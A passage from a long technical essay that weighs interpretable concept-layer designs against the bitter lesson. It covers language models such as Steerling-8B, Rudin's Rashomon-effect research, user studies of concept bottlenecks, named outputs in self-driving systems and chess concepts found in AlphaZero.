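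The overlap also changed during training. It rose sharply in the last third of the main run, fell in mid-training and reached its highest reported value, 2.86, after Steerling was trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs suggests concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary text.

These measures are good evidence that the module still does what its training rewards at 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model. For example, the name-matching score depends on which tokens a concept promotes, so it can't detect a concept that promotes the right words but is active in the wrong passages. A stronger test would be to train a second model on shuffled labels, so that "football matches" might mark passages about tax law. If the second model performed equally well and had a similar concept contribution, neither the performance nor the contribution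 would depend on what the concepts mean.

### What other readable designs cost

Other researchers have made language models more readable by restricting different parts of them, and most did not use concepts that people had chosen.

Concept bottleneck language models, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the models most similar to Steerling. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for specific tasks, such as sorting news into world affairs, sport, business and technology. Gao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) that these models have a residual channel beside the concept layer. Adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this channel, so the model has to use the concept layer for that information. Gao and colleagues class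 such designs as hybrids that give up some faithfulness to gain capability.

Weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections between a model's internal units, but nobody chooses in advance what the units will mean. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others and people can trace how a small group of units performs a task. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

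Mack and colleagues designed the ParityTransformer as an alternative that uses fewer resources. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which does much of the layer's computation. In a ParityTransformer, the MLP can use only a small selection from a very large set of features. Storing a list of numbers for every feature would take too much memory, so the program calculates each list from the feature's index number when needed. Each number's sign depends on whether certain binary digits of the index add up to an odd or even number, a property called parity. The formula contains no information about language, so the features get their meanings entirely from training.

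Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary model with about the same loss. With 1.3 billion parameters, a ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to about match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many. Each token also took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. With about 200 million parameters, it needed 9.4 times as many tokens and 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times as long overall.

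In return, the MLPs have no residual channel that could carry other information. In three tests, researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models. But the features did worse on an automated test of how well a language model could describe them, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. Forcing a model to compute with a small set of features doesn't guarantee that people will find those features easy to name.

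Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to measure how much of a model's activity the features miss. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced some of the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, because the features were incomplete. Researchers can avoid this loss by studying the features while GPT-4 runs normally. They could also restore the original activity exactly by adding back the reconstruction error, as Steerling's residual does.

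The table compares these costs. The last column shows how long hardware progress would take to make up for each one at Sutton's eighteen-month doubling rate.

| Design | What people can read | Who chose the concepts | Compute penalty | Hardware progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Part of the last step before each token | Software, before training; others learned | No reliable estimate | – |
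| ParityTransformer | The input to every MLP | Nobody; learned | 8–14× | 4.5 to 6 years |
| GPT-4 run through an autoencoder | The activity that the autoencoder reconstructs | Nobody; learned | About 10× | 5 years |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Small circuits of connected units | Nobody; learned | 100–1,000× | 10 to 15 years |

The three designs with large penalties use no human-chosen concepts, so the bitter lesson's objection to building in human knowledge does not explain those penalties. The penalties come from forcing a model to compute with few features or connections, or from replacing its activity with an incomplete reconstruction. Steerling uses concepts fixed in advance, but its predictions can bypass them. These experiments therefore do not measure the penalty for making a general language model work only through human-chosen concepts, which could be higher than any in the table.

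## Whether the lesson applies when the purpose is inspection

Sutton compares all the methods in his essay by measured performance, such as whether a chess program wins or how many words a speech recogniser gets right. A design that falls behind has therefore failed at what its builders wanted. People who add a concept layer for inspection also want to notice the model's errors, correct them, and establish who is responsible when an error does harm. If the model's owner knowingly gave up some performance to be able to inspect it, a higher score for an unconstrained model does not show that the constraint was a mistake.

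The need for inspection can justify a concept layer that limits a capable model's performance, but this answers only part of the argument against such layers. The layer will mislead the people who inspect it if information bypasses it, and it will be of no use to them if its builders abandon it.

### What people want to inspect

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper describes COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If the people who fill in its survey mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The company keeps its formula secret, so a defendant cannot easily show that a mistake changed the score. COMPAS also ignores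 the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A published formula would make both problems much easier to find.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can fully establish whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, without interpretability. Its reason is that alignment depends on what a model optimises for. Two models could give the same answers in every test and still pursue different goals. If the paper is right, people will still need to inspect models as they become more capable. But the argument supports interpretability of any kind, including methods that name a model's features after training, so it does not favour a layer of concepts that people chose beforehand.

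### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Sceptics cite the bitter lesson against interpretability research. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies that the improvements this research leads to need not be customised systems. He notes that scaling up transformers' early scheme for tracking word order would not have been enough to handle very long texts.

This reply accepts the sceptics' standard, since it defends interpretability as a way to build better-performing models. Potts discusses the objection about safety separately and calls it the "hardest-hitting" of all. In August 2025, he had no success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found the cause by examining the model's internal activity. Potts writes that if his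 livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate eventually.

The purpose argument therefore needs evidence that inspection works. It would need less evidence if readable models performed as well as others, which some researchers say is often true.

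### Many models that fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often predict the same dataset about equally well. He also thought that simplicity and accuracy conflict. Rudin (2025) disputes this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that if a problem has a great many good models, some of them are probably simple enough to read.

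A dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO illustrates the effect. It contains 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, and the task is to predict who will default. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on it. To find out which facts each model relied on, they shuffled one fact at a time among the borrowers and measured how much the model's loss rose.

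| Model | Accuracy | Rise in loss: outside risk estimate shuffled | Rise in loss: recent credit enquiries shuffled | Rise in loss: share of credit in use shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

FICO released the data for a competition in which entrants were supposed to build an opaque model and then explain it, because the organisers did not expect a readable model to do as well. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2% accuracy, and a single decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%. The readable additive model combines scores for groups of related facts. The differences in accuracy are too small to matter, but the models rely on very different facts.

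Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when a simple, accurate model must exist. They define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a class *F* whose training error *L* is within a tolerance *θ* of the best model's:

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ* }

Suppose every model in this set has a simple model close to it, and models with similar predictions have similar errors. If the set contains *B* complex models that are far enough apart, each is close to a different simple model, so there are at least *B* simple models that are nearly as good. A larger set therefore contains more simple models.

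They estimated the size of the set on 38 tabular datasets by sampling decision trees, and compared five common learning algorithms. On the datasets where the set was largest, the algorithms' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other. Even on those datasets, only about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰ was good, so finding a readable one takes a deliberate search. Five points is a generous tolerance, because many of the accuracy gaps measured for concept bottlenecks are smaller.

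Rudin argues that readable models can even end up more accurate. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Sutton compares how well methods do a given task, not how easily they let people find errors in the data, so his history largely leaves out this kind of gain.

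### From tables to photographs and text

Much of this evidence depends on noise. Whether someone released from prison commits another crime depends partly on things no database contains, such as whether that person finds a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) how such randomness favours simple models. It makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents in its training data and do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to simpler models, and a larger share of those are good. On four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as noise increased.

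Labeling a clear photograph of a crow involves little noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that very few models are good when a complicated rule determines the right answer without noise. They note that some designs are clearly better than others for images and text, unlike for tables, and they limit their main claim to noisy tabular data. Text contains noise, because nobody can predict every next word. But the error that Semenova and colleagues attribute to noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. Language models train on so much text that noise gives their builders little reason to prefer a simple model.

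The columns of a table also have names already, such as "age" or "prior arrests". A concept bottleneck must first compute its named values from pixels or words, so only its final step resembles a tabular problem. The Rashomon effect is therefore a reason to expect that a readable final step can be accurate if the concepts are adequate, but hardly any reason to expect that a list of concepts will be adequate.

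Rudin's example from vision does not fill that gap. Some of her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical blue jay's head, and add up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the typical parts were selected in training, not by people, so the result is evidence for readable models in general but not for concepts that people choose.

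### What a two-point loss has to buy

In perception and language, then, builders should expect a concept layer to reduce accuracy. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that is right 92% of the time and a readable one that is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer checks every prediction. In 1,000 cases, the opaque model makes 80 errors and the readable one makes 100. The reviewer's figures below are invented.

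| Model and reviewer | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque; reviewer catches 10% of errors | 8 | 0 | 72 |
| Readable; reviewer catches 40% | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Readable; a third of reviewers ignore the concepts and catch only 10% | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Readable; reviewer catches 40% but overturns 2% of correct predictions | 40 | 18 | 78 |

If the reviewer catches 28% of the readable model's errors, the hospital makes as many mistakes overall as it would with the more accurate model. Above that rate, it makes fewer. This advantage nearly disappears if a third of reviewers ignore the concepts. It reverses if reviewers overturn even a small share of the correct predictions, because there are nine times as many of those as errors.

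The same two-point gap in accuracy is harder for a reviewer to make up when both models are better. If the opaque model is right 99% of the time and the readable one 97%, they make 10 and 30 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 10% of the opaque model's errors leaves nine, so the readable model's reviewer would have to catch 70% to match that. The break-even rate stays the same as models improve only if the accuracy gap shrinks in proportion to the remaining errors.

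Inspection also has purposes that error counts don't measure. A patient may be entitled to a reason even when the prediction is right, and an investigator may need to know whether a wrong prediction came from the model or from the person who entered the data. A hospital could reasonably accept a few more errors in exchange for this information, but it should know how many more to expect.

### Competitors and weak models

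A company that accepts such a loss may lose customers to one that doesn't. George Hotz's rule against traffic cones in driving software is advice to companies that compete on how well their cars drive. Rudin describes a commercial pressure that exists even when a readable model is equally accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, but a company has no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. The comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its formula would apparently be readable if its developer published it.

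Rudin sees policy as the only way to counter this pressure, and suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. Under the first, nobody could use an opaque model if a readable one performed equally well. This would not protect a company whose concept layer lowers accuracy by two points, because its competitors' opaque models would still be legal. The second, weaker rule would make companies that sell opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justified choosing an opaque model.

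The strength of the pressure also depends on whether the disadvantage grows. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a small, fixed offset and concludes that a readable model could compete with the most advanced ones. If the disadvantage grows instead, a company with a concept layer will need a stronger legal requirement or more patient customers each year.

A related objection is that a readable model can't protect anyone if it is too inaccurate to use. If doctors abandon it for a better opaque model, patients gain nothing from its concept layer. This limits how much accuracy is worth giving up for inspection, but the limit depends on what people would use instead. A model that is right 80% of the time may be useless when another is right 95% of the time, yet valuable to people who would otherwise be right 75% of the time.

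### How a correction changes the answer

Correcting a concept is the most direct way for a person to use a concept layer, because the final step then runs again with the new value. Suppose the final step computes a severity score as a weighted sum in which "bone spur" has a weight of 0.8. The model estimates 0.9 for a knee X-ray, but a radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and enters 0. The score falls by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the other terms in the sum stay the same.

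Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the labels in the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Bird identification also became much more accurate, but only after they corrected several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours at once.

Good predictions did not guarantee that corrections would work. One knee model had learned mainly to predict the grade and made little use of the concept labels. When the researchers gave it the true concept values, its error rose slightly, because its final step had learned to use numbers that meant something else. On the bird task, feeding the final step probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of raw scores made corrections more effective, but raised the model's error without corrections from 19.9%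 to 22.4%.

Residual channels create a similar conflict, because the designs that lose the least performance can be the least useful for correction. Koh and colleagues warn that the information these channels carry may include the concept someone is trying to correct. If a radiologist deletes a predicted bone spur and the channel still carries evidence of it, the grade may hardly change. A network that predicts concepts alongside its answer, without using them, will not respond to corrections at all.

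These simulations assume that every correction is right, but real experts make mistakes. The bird labels were also especially helpful because they described each species rather than each photograph, so correcting a wing colour to the species' usual one gives the model a clue about the species. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes of visible parts, and still called the bird results optimistic.

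### What people did with the concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the benefit on 705 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they classified sparrows as one of two species, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items without being told the right answers. The model predicted eight of the ten correctly.

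The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. The table shows how often participants' own final answers were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The prediction and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants did better with concepts than with no support in both experiments. But neither kind of concept support did significantly better overall than the prediction alone, which is the comparison that matters for a concept layer. Among the emails that the model got wrong, the only significant difference was that participants who could see its concepts but not change them judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

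Participants mostly used corrections as intended. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For the emails, the rates were 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can disagree about whether a message creates time pressure. Corrections were associated with better answers only for the sparrows, where participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't.

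About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone. But the people who did change concepts may have been more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for emails. This is weak evidence, since the two tasks differ in many ways.

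The conditions also favoured the concept layer. Each model had only six concepts, and the researchers chose sparrow photographs in which all six were visible and checked the labels by hand. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a particular user if that user, given the same information in familiar terms, would reach the same results. A patient person could check all 64 combinations of six yes-or-no concepts, but nobody could check every combination of the 112 attributes in the usual bird model.

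Still, the results suggest that a small loss of model accuracy need not matter much to the people using the model. Participants who saw only the sparrow prediction were right 85% of the time when it was correct and, judging by their overall score, about 55% of the time when it was wrong. Given that 30-point gap, a model two points more accurate would have raised participants' accuracy by only 0.6 points (0.02 × 30) if they had responded to it the same way. The concepts seemed to add three or four points, although the experiment was too small to rule out no effect. Bogani and colleagues did not include a more accurate opaque model, which would have tested the trade-off directly.

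Most of the apparent gain on sparrows came from participants accepting correct predictions more often, rather than from catching wrong ones. Even when they could change the concepts, they rejected 11% of the correct predictions. This did little harm compared with the errors of a model that was wrong a fifth of the time. In the hospital example, rejecting correct predictions at the same rate would add 99 errors per 1,000 cases, about as many as the readable model makes on its own. As models improve, people will help only if they can judge the concepts more reliably than the model can, though they need not be able to give the answer themselves.

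## Named intermediate representations in self-driving cars

Companies that build self-driving cars compete on how well the cars drive, but they also have strong reasons to want systems they can inspect, because a mistake can kill someone. Their designs therefore show whether companies keep named layers under commercial pressure.

The traditional design is modular. One program finds the objects around the car and draws a three-dimensional box around each, another tracks the boxes over time, and others map the lanes and predict where each road user will go. A planner then chooses the car's path. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) notes that planners in industry have often consisted of handwritten if-then rules. An end-to-end design instead uses one network, trained to turn camera images into a path or driving commands.

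Suppose a car brakes too late for a cyclist. In a modular system, an engineer can check whether the detector missed the cyclist, the predictor wrongly predicted that she would turn out of the car's path, or the planner failed to act on a correct prediction. The engineer can then test that module on thousands of other cyclists. In a pure end-to-end system, the engineer can see the images and the late braking, but there are no named intermediate outputs to check.

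Driving ought to suit named layers better than bird identification does, because people designed roads around lanes, stop signs and traffic lights, and wrote traffic law in the same terms.

### Hotz and Tesla

Hotz defends his rule against mentioning traffic cones in driving software by arguing that human DNA contains no reference to cones. People therefore learn about them from experience, and he thinks a machine that drives like a person should too. He doesn't apply the rule to trains, because reacting to railway signals is simple enough to code and test. His argument is about what programmers write by hand and doesn't address whether a car should be able to report the cones it has learned to recognise.

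Tesla made the best-known switch to end-to-end driving. According to the company's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024), Elon Musk calls end-to-end networks "the right solution for scalable autonomy".

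Tesla reintroduced some of the human rules through the training data. At a demonstration of the new software, Musk said that it had no line of code about roundabouts, the motoring site InsideEVs reports. The car also rolled past a stop sign. According to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely at stop signs, and Musk said that regulators had insisted on training the system to obey the signs.

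Tesla's switch is good evidence against handwritten driving rules, but weaker evidence against named outputs, because Tesla kept some. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described the network in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). According to a summary by Sawyer Merritt, the network can output objects, road boundaries, signs and traffic lights to help engineers find faults, but these outputs don't control the car.

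### Mobileye's case for a model of the road

Mobileye, which sells driving systems to car makers, has published the most detailed argument for keeping named layers. In *Autonomous decisions*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), defend a "sensing state" that describes the positions of road users, lanes, obstacles and drivable space. They grant that it may leave out something the planner needs, but argue that each part of the system needs far less data than one large network would and is less likely to fail in situations missing from its training data.

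Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the problem of rare situations with a calculation. Mobileye's target is 10 million hours of driving between failures. Suppose an end-to-end system has reached 1 million, and its remaining failures come from 1,000 situations that each occur once in a billion hours. A million cars each driving an hour a day would meet one of these situations each day. To reach the target, engineers would have to fix 900 of them, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take about three years. Their assumptions imply more than six, because each fix makes the next failure rarer. With 100 situations left, the cars would meet one only every ten days. But as they acknowledge, nobody knows the true distribution of rare failures.

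Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has been cited as proof that an engineered system keeps enough information to drive safely. Waymo later reported that its system's components also exchange learned information that has no names, which weakens the example.

Learning to produce a sensing state can help a network even if its driving commands don't depend on that state. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a farm vehicle, which is much more likely to appear at the side of the road than directly in front of the car. A network trained to detect every vehicle in view can learn from all these sightings, whereas one trained only to imitate driving learns little from a vehicle that doesn't affect how the driver behaves.

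Mobileye also argues for public control over how self-driving cars behave. A child might run out from behind a row of parked vehicles, for example, and how fast a car should pass them depends on how people weigh safety against delay. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, say that regulators should be able to see and influence that choice. They called end-to-end learning "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving, but Mobileye has since softened its position, and in *Compound AI* (2025) it describes its design as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts.

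### What Waymo keeps

Waymo agrees with much of the bitter lesson. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and that this became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant.

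Waymo's driving model produces named outputs even though it is trained end to end. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model pass each other embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no assigned meanings, and training adjusts the whole model. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses to check planned paths, run simulations and grade the car's driving.

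For example, engineers may want to know how the car would react if another vehicle suddenly cut across three lanes. They need to be able to move that vehicle in the simulation, which is difficult if it exists only as a pattern in unnamed numbers. Waymo can generate artificial camera and lidar data from a compact description of the scene. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.)

In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path that the planner proposes and can reject one that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. Named outputs therefore have less influence on driving than in a strict bottleneck, but more than in Tesla's debugging tools. The planner can use unnamed information, but the validation layer can reject its path because of a named obstacle.

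Suppose a ladder has fallen onto the road and the model doesn't list it as an object. In a strict modular system, the planner would have no information about it. Waymo's planner might still avoid the ladder, because the embeddings can carry information missing from the list, much as a residual channel does in a language model. But if the planner doesn't avoid it, a check that relies on listed objects won't catch the mistake. The objects and the embeddings also come from the same sensor encoder, so one error there could cause errors in both the planner and the check.

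### Why the companies' safety records don't settle it

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's own safety figures for the first 170 million, up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, in each of three categories: crashes that set off an airbag, injured someone or caused a serious injury. These figures suggest that a system can keep named outputs and still drive very well, but not that the named outputs made it safer.

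Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the effect of named intermediate representations, because the companies also differ in other ways. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, while a slide by Mobileye executives Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* lists Tesla as using only cameras. The companies also train on different data. Waymo's record comes from the cities where it runs its service, whereas Tesla had released its software to about 1.8 million vehicles across North America by early 2024, with drivers supervising it. The crash rate of a supervised system depends partly on how often the driver prevents an accident.

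Waymo's and Tesla's designs may also differ less than their public arguments suggest. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns about competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its model end to end.

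### UniAD and its named tasks

Academic experiments can change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. The most influential design in this research is UniAD, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network, so mistakes in the final plan can change how the network detects objects.

UniAD represents each object or piece of road with a query, a list of 256 learned numbers. The network can turn a query into a readable box or path, but it passes the query itself to later modules. The planner also receives a learned bird's-eye view of the scene, so it doesn't depend on the readable outputs alone.

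Hu and colleagues tested the design on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The network plans a few seconds ahead, and the test measures how far its planned path is from the human driver's and how often the car would have hit something. They trained versions of the network with different tasks.

| Tasks trained | Distance from the driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
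| All tasks, in separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning, with tracking, mapping and motion prediction feeding into it | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus occupancy prediction | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Occupancy prediction estimates which patches of ground will have something on them. The named tasks improved planning only when the modules were connected, and made planning slightly worse when they were in separate branches.

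UniAD also uses one readable output, its occupancy map, directly. When the network runs, a final step pushes the planned path away from areas the map marks as occupied. Hu and colleagues found that this lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) found instead that removing the step lowered UniAD's average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. The step often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects.

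The two studies measured collisions differently. The original test left out pedestrians and the direction the car was facing, and divided the ground into half-metre squares. That test found collisions 0.38% of the time even for the human drivers' real paths. Weng and colleagues corrected these faults, so their result is more reliable.

### Planning from readable outputs alone

Weng and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to comparing a strict concept bottleneck with an unconstrained network. They removed the bird's-eye view from an improved version of UniAD and gave the planner information from only one module at a time. For each module, they compared planning from its readable output with planning from its learned queries.

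| Module | Collisions, readable output | Collisions, queries | Distance from the driver's path, readable output | Distance from the driver's path, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | 0.97% | 0.14% | 1.10 m | 0.54 m |
| Mapping | 1.22% | 0.20% | 1.59 m | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% | 3.26 m | 0.78 m |

With the bird's-eye view, the planner had a collision rate of 0.13% and an average distance of 0.53 m. It did almost as well with queries from motion prediction but much worse with the readable boxes from the same module, so the queries carried information that the boxes left out. However, a planner that gets boxes without lanes, or lanes without boxes, lacks much of the information it needs. Weng and colleagues didn't test all three readable outputs together, so the loss from a complete named layer could be much smaller.

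Learning the named tasks during training still helped the planner, much as ownership predictions helped KataGo. In another experiment, the planner used only the bird's-eye view and received none of the other modules' outputs. Leaving occupancy prediction out of training raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and leaving out motion prediction raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the planned path was in the wrong lane 3.03% of the time instead of 1.20%.

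PARA-Drive, the system that Weng and colleagues built from these results, can switch off its named modules while driving, which makes it almost three times as fast as UniAD. An engineer can turn them back on to see what the network detects, but correcting a misplaced pedestrian in those outputs would not change the car's planned path.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Recorded drives are a weak test of whether a planner uses its camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the car is going straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. They trained a small network on the car's own motion and a basic navigation command, without camera images. Its collision rate was 0.37%, the same as a version of UniAD that also received the car's motion, though the small network's paths hit the edge of the road more often.

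In a test of VAD, another network with named tasks, replacing the camera images with blank ones made the object and map outputs fail completely but barely changed the planned paths. Anyone reading those outputs to understand the plan would have been misled about what the plan depended on.

A different kind of training may be able to replace the named tasks. Li and Cui (2024), in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, removed all of these tasks and summarised the scene in 16 learned lists of numbers. They also trained their network to predict its own future bird's-eye view, which requires no human labels. On nuScenes, its paths were 27% closer to the human driver's than UniAD's were, its collision rate was about half as high, and it trained 13 times as fast. These results fit the bitter lesson, although the network also differed from UniAD in other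 ways.

Li and Cui's network also beat VAD by 48.6 points on a 100-point driving score in a closed-loop test, where the car drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. *HiP-AD* (2025) kept its named perception tasks but found that running them in parallel with planning, with repeated exchanges between the two, worked significantly better than finishing perception first. The order of the modules can therefore limit performance even if the concepts are adequate.

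UniAD scored only 45 in a closed-loop test in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Much of the problem was its planner, which compressed everything about the scene into a single query. With a new training objective, UniAD scored 40.5 with its original planner and 59.4 with one that used separate queries to judge different aspects of a path. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes that PARA-Drive's design still lacks closed-loop validation. The penalty for planning from readable outputs could therefore be quite different in closed-loop driving, where a car's mistakes affect what it encounters next.

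## Human concepts that arise from training

Human concepts and learned representations may overlap, although the argument against concept layers treats them as opposites. For example, a freely trained network might form a variable for "hooked beak" because hooked beaks are a good clue to a bird's species. Requiring this concept in a layer would then change little about what the network computes. But if free training usually produces something quite different, requiring a list of human concepts moves the network away from what works best. Several research groups have looked inside freely trained networks for concepts that people already used.

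### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test of whether human concepts arise from training because it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and for 116 other concepts they programmed themselves.

They used linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a concept's value from a network's internal activity:

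predicted value = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of numbers in one of the network's layers. The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to up to 100,000 positions from human games, pushing most of the weights towards zero, and left AlphaZero unchanged. They then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions.

The probe has to be simple because the position of the pieces determines how safe a king is. A powerful enough program could work out king safety from the board alone, and we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success. By the data-processing inequality, the network's layers cannot add information about the position, but they can rearrange it so that a weighted sum is enough to recover a concept. Probes generally did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network. In AlphaZero, their accuracy for many concepts rose quickly after about 32,000 of its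 million training steps. Across the network's twenty layers, accuracy usually levelled off by the tenth.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights and other pieces. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Mobility and king safety became important later than material.

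Some of the matches later weakened. AlphaZero's activity at first became better at predicting Stockfish's score for threats, then became worse as its play improved further. AlphaZero may have stopped using the concept of a threat, or it may only have moved away from Stockfish's formula for it. Another probe makes the second explanation plausible. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score gave White a much higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for them in its evaluation. A network can therefore contain a better version of a human concept than the one researchers test for.

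### Grammar in BERT and solving rules in NeuroSAT

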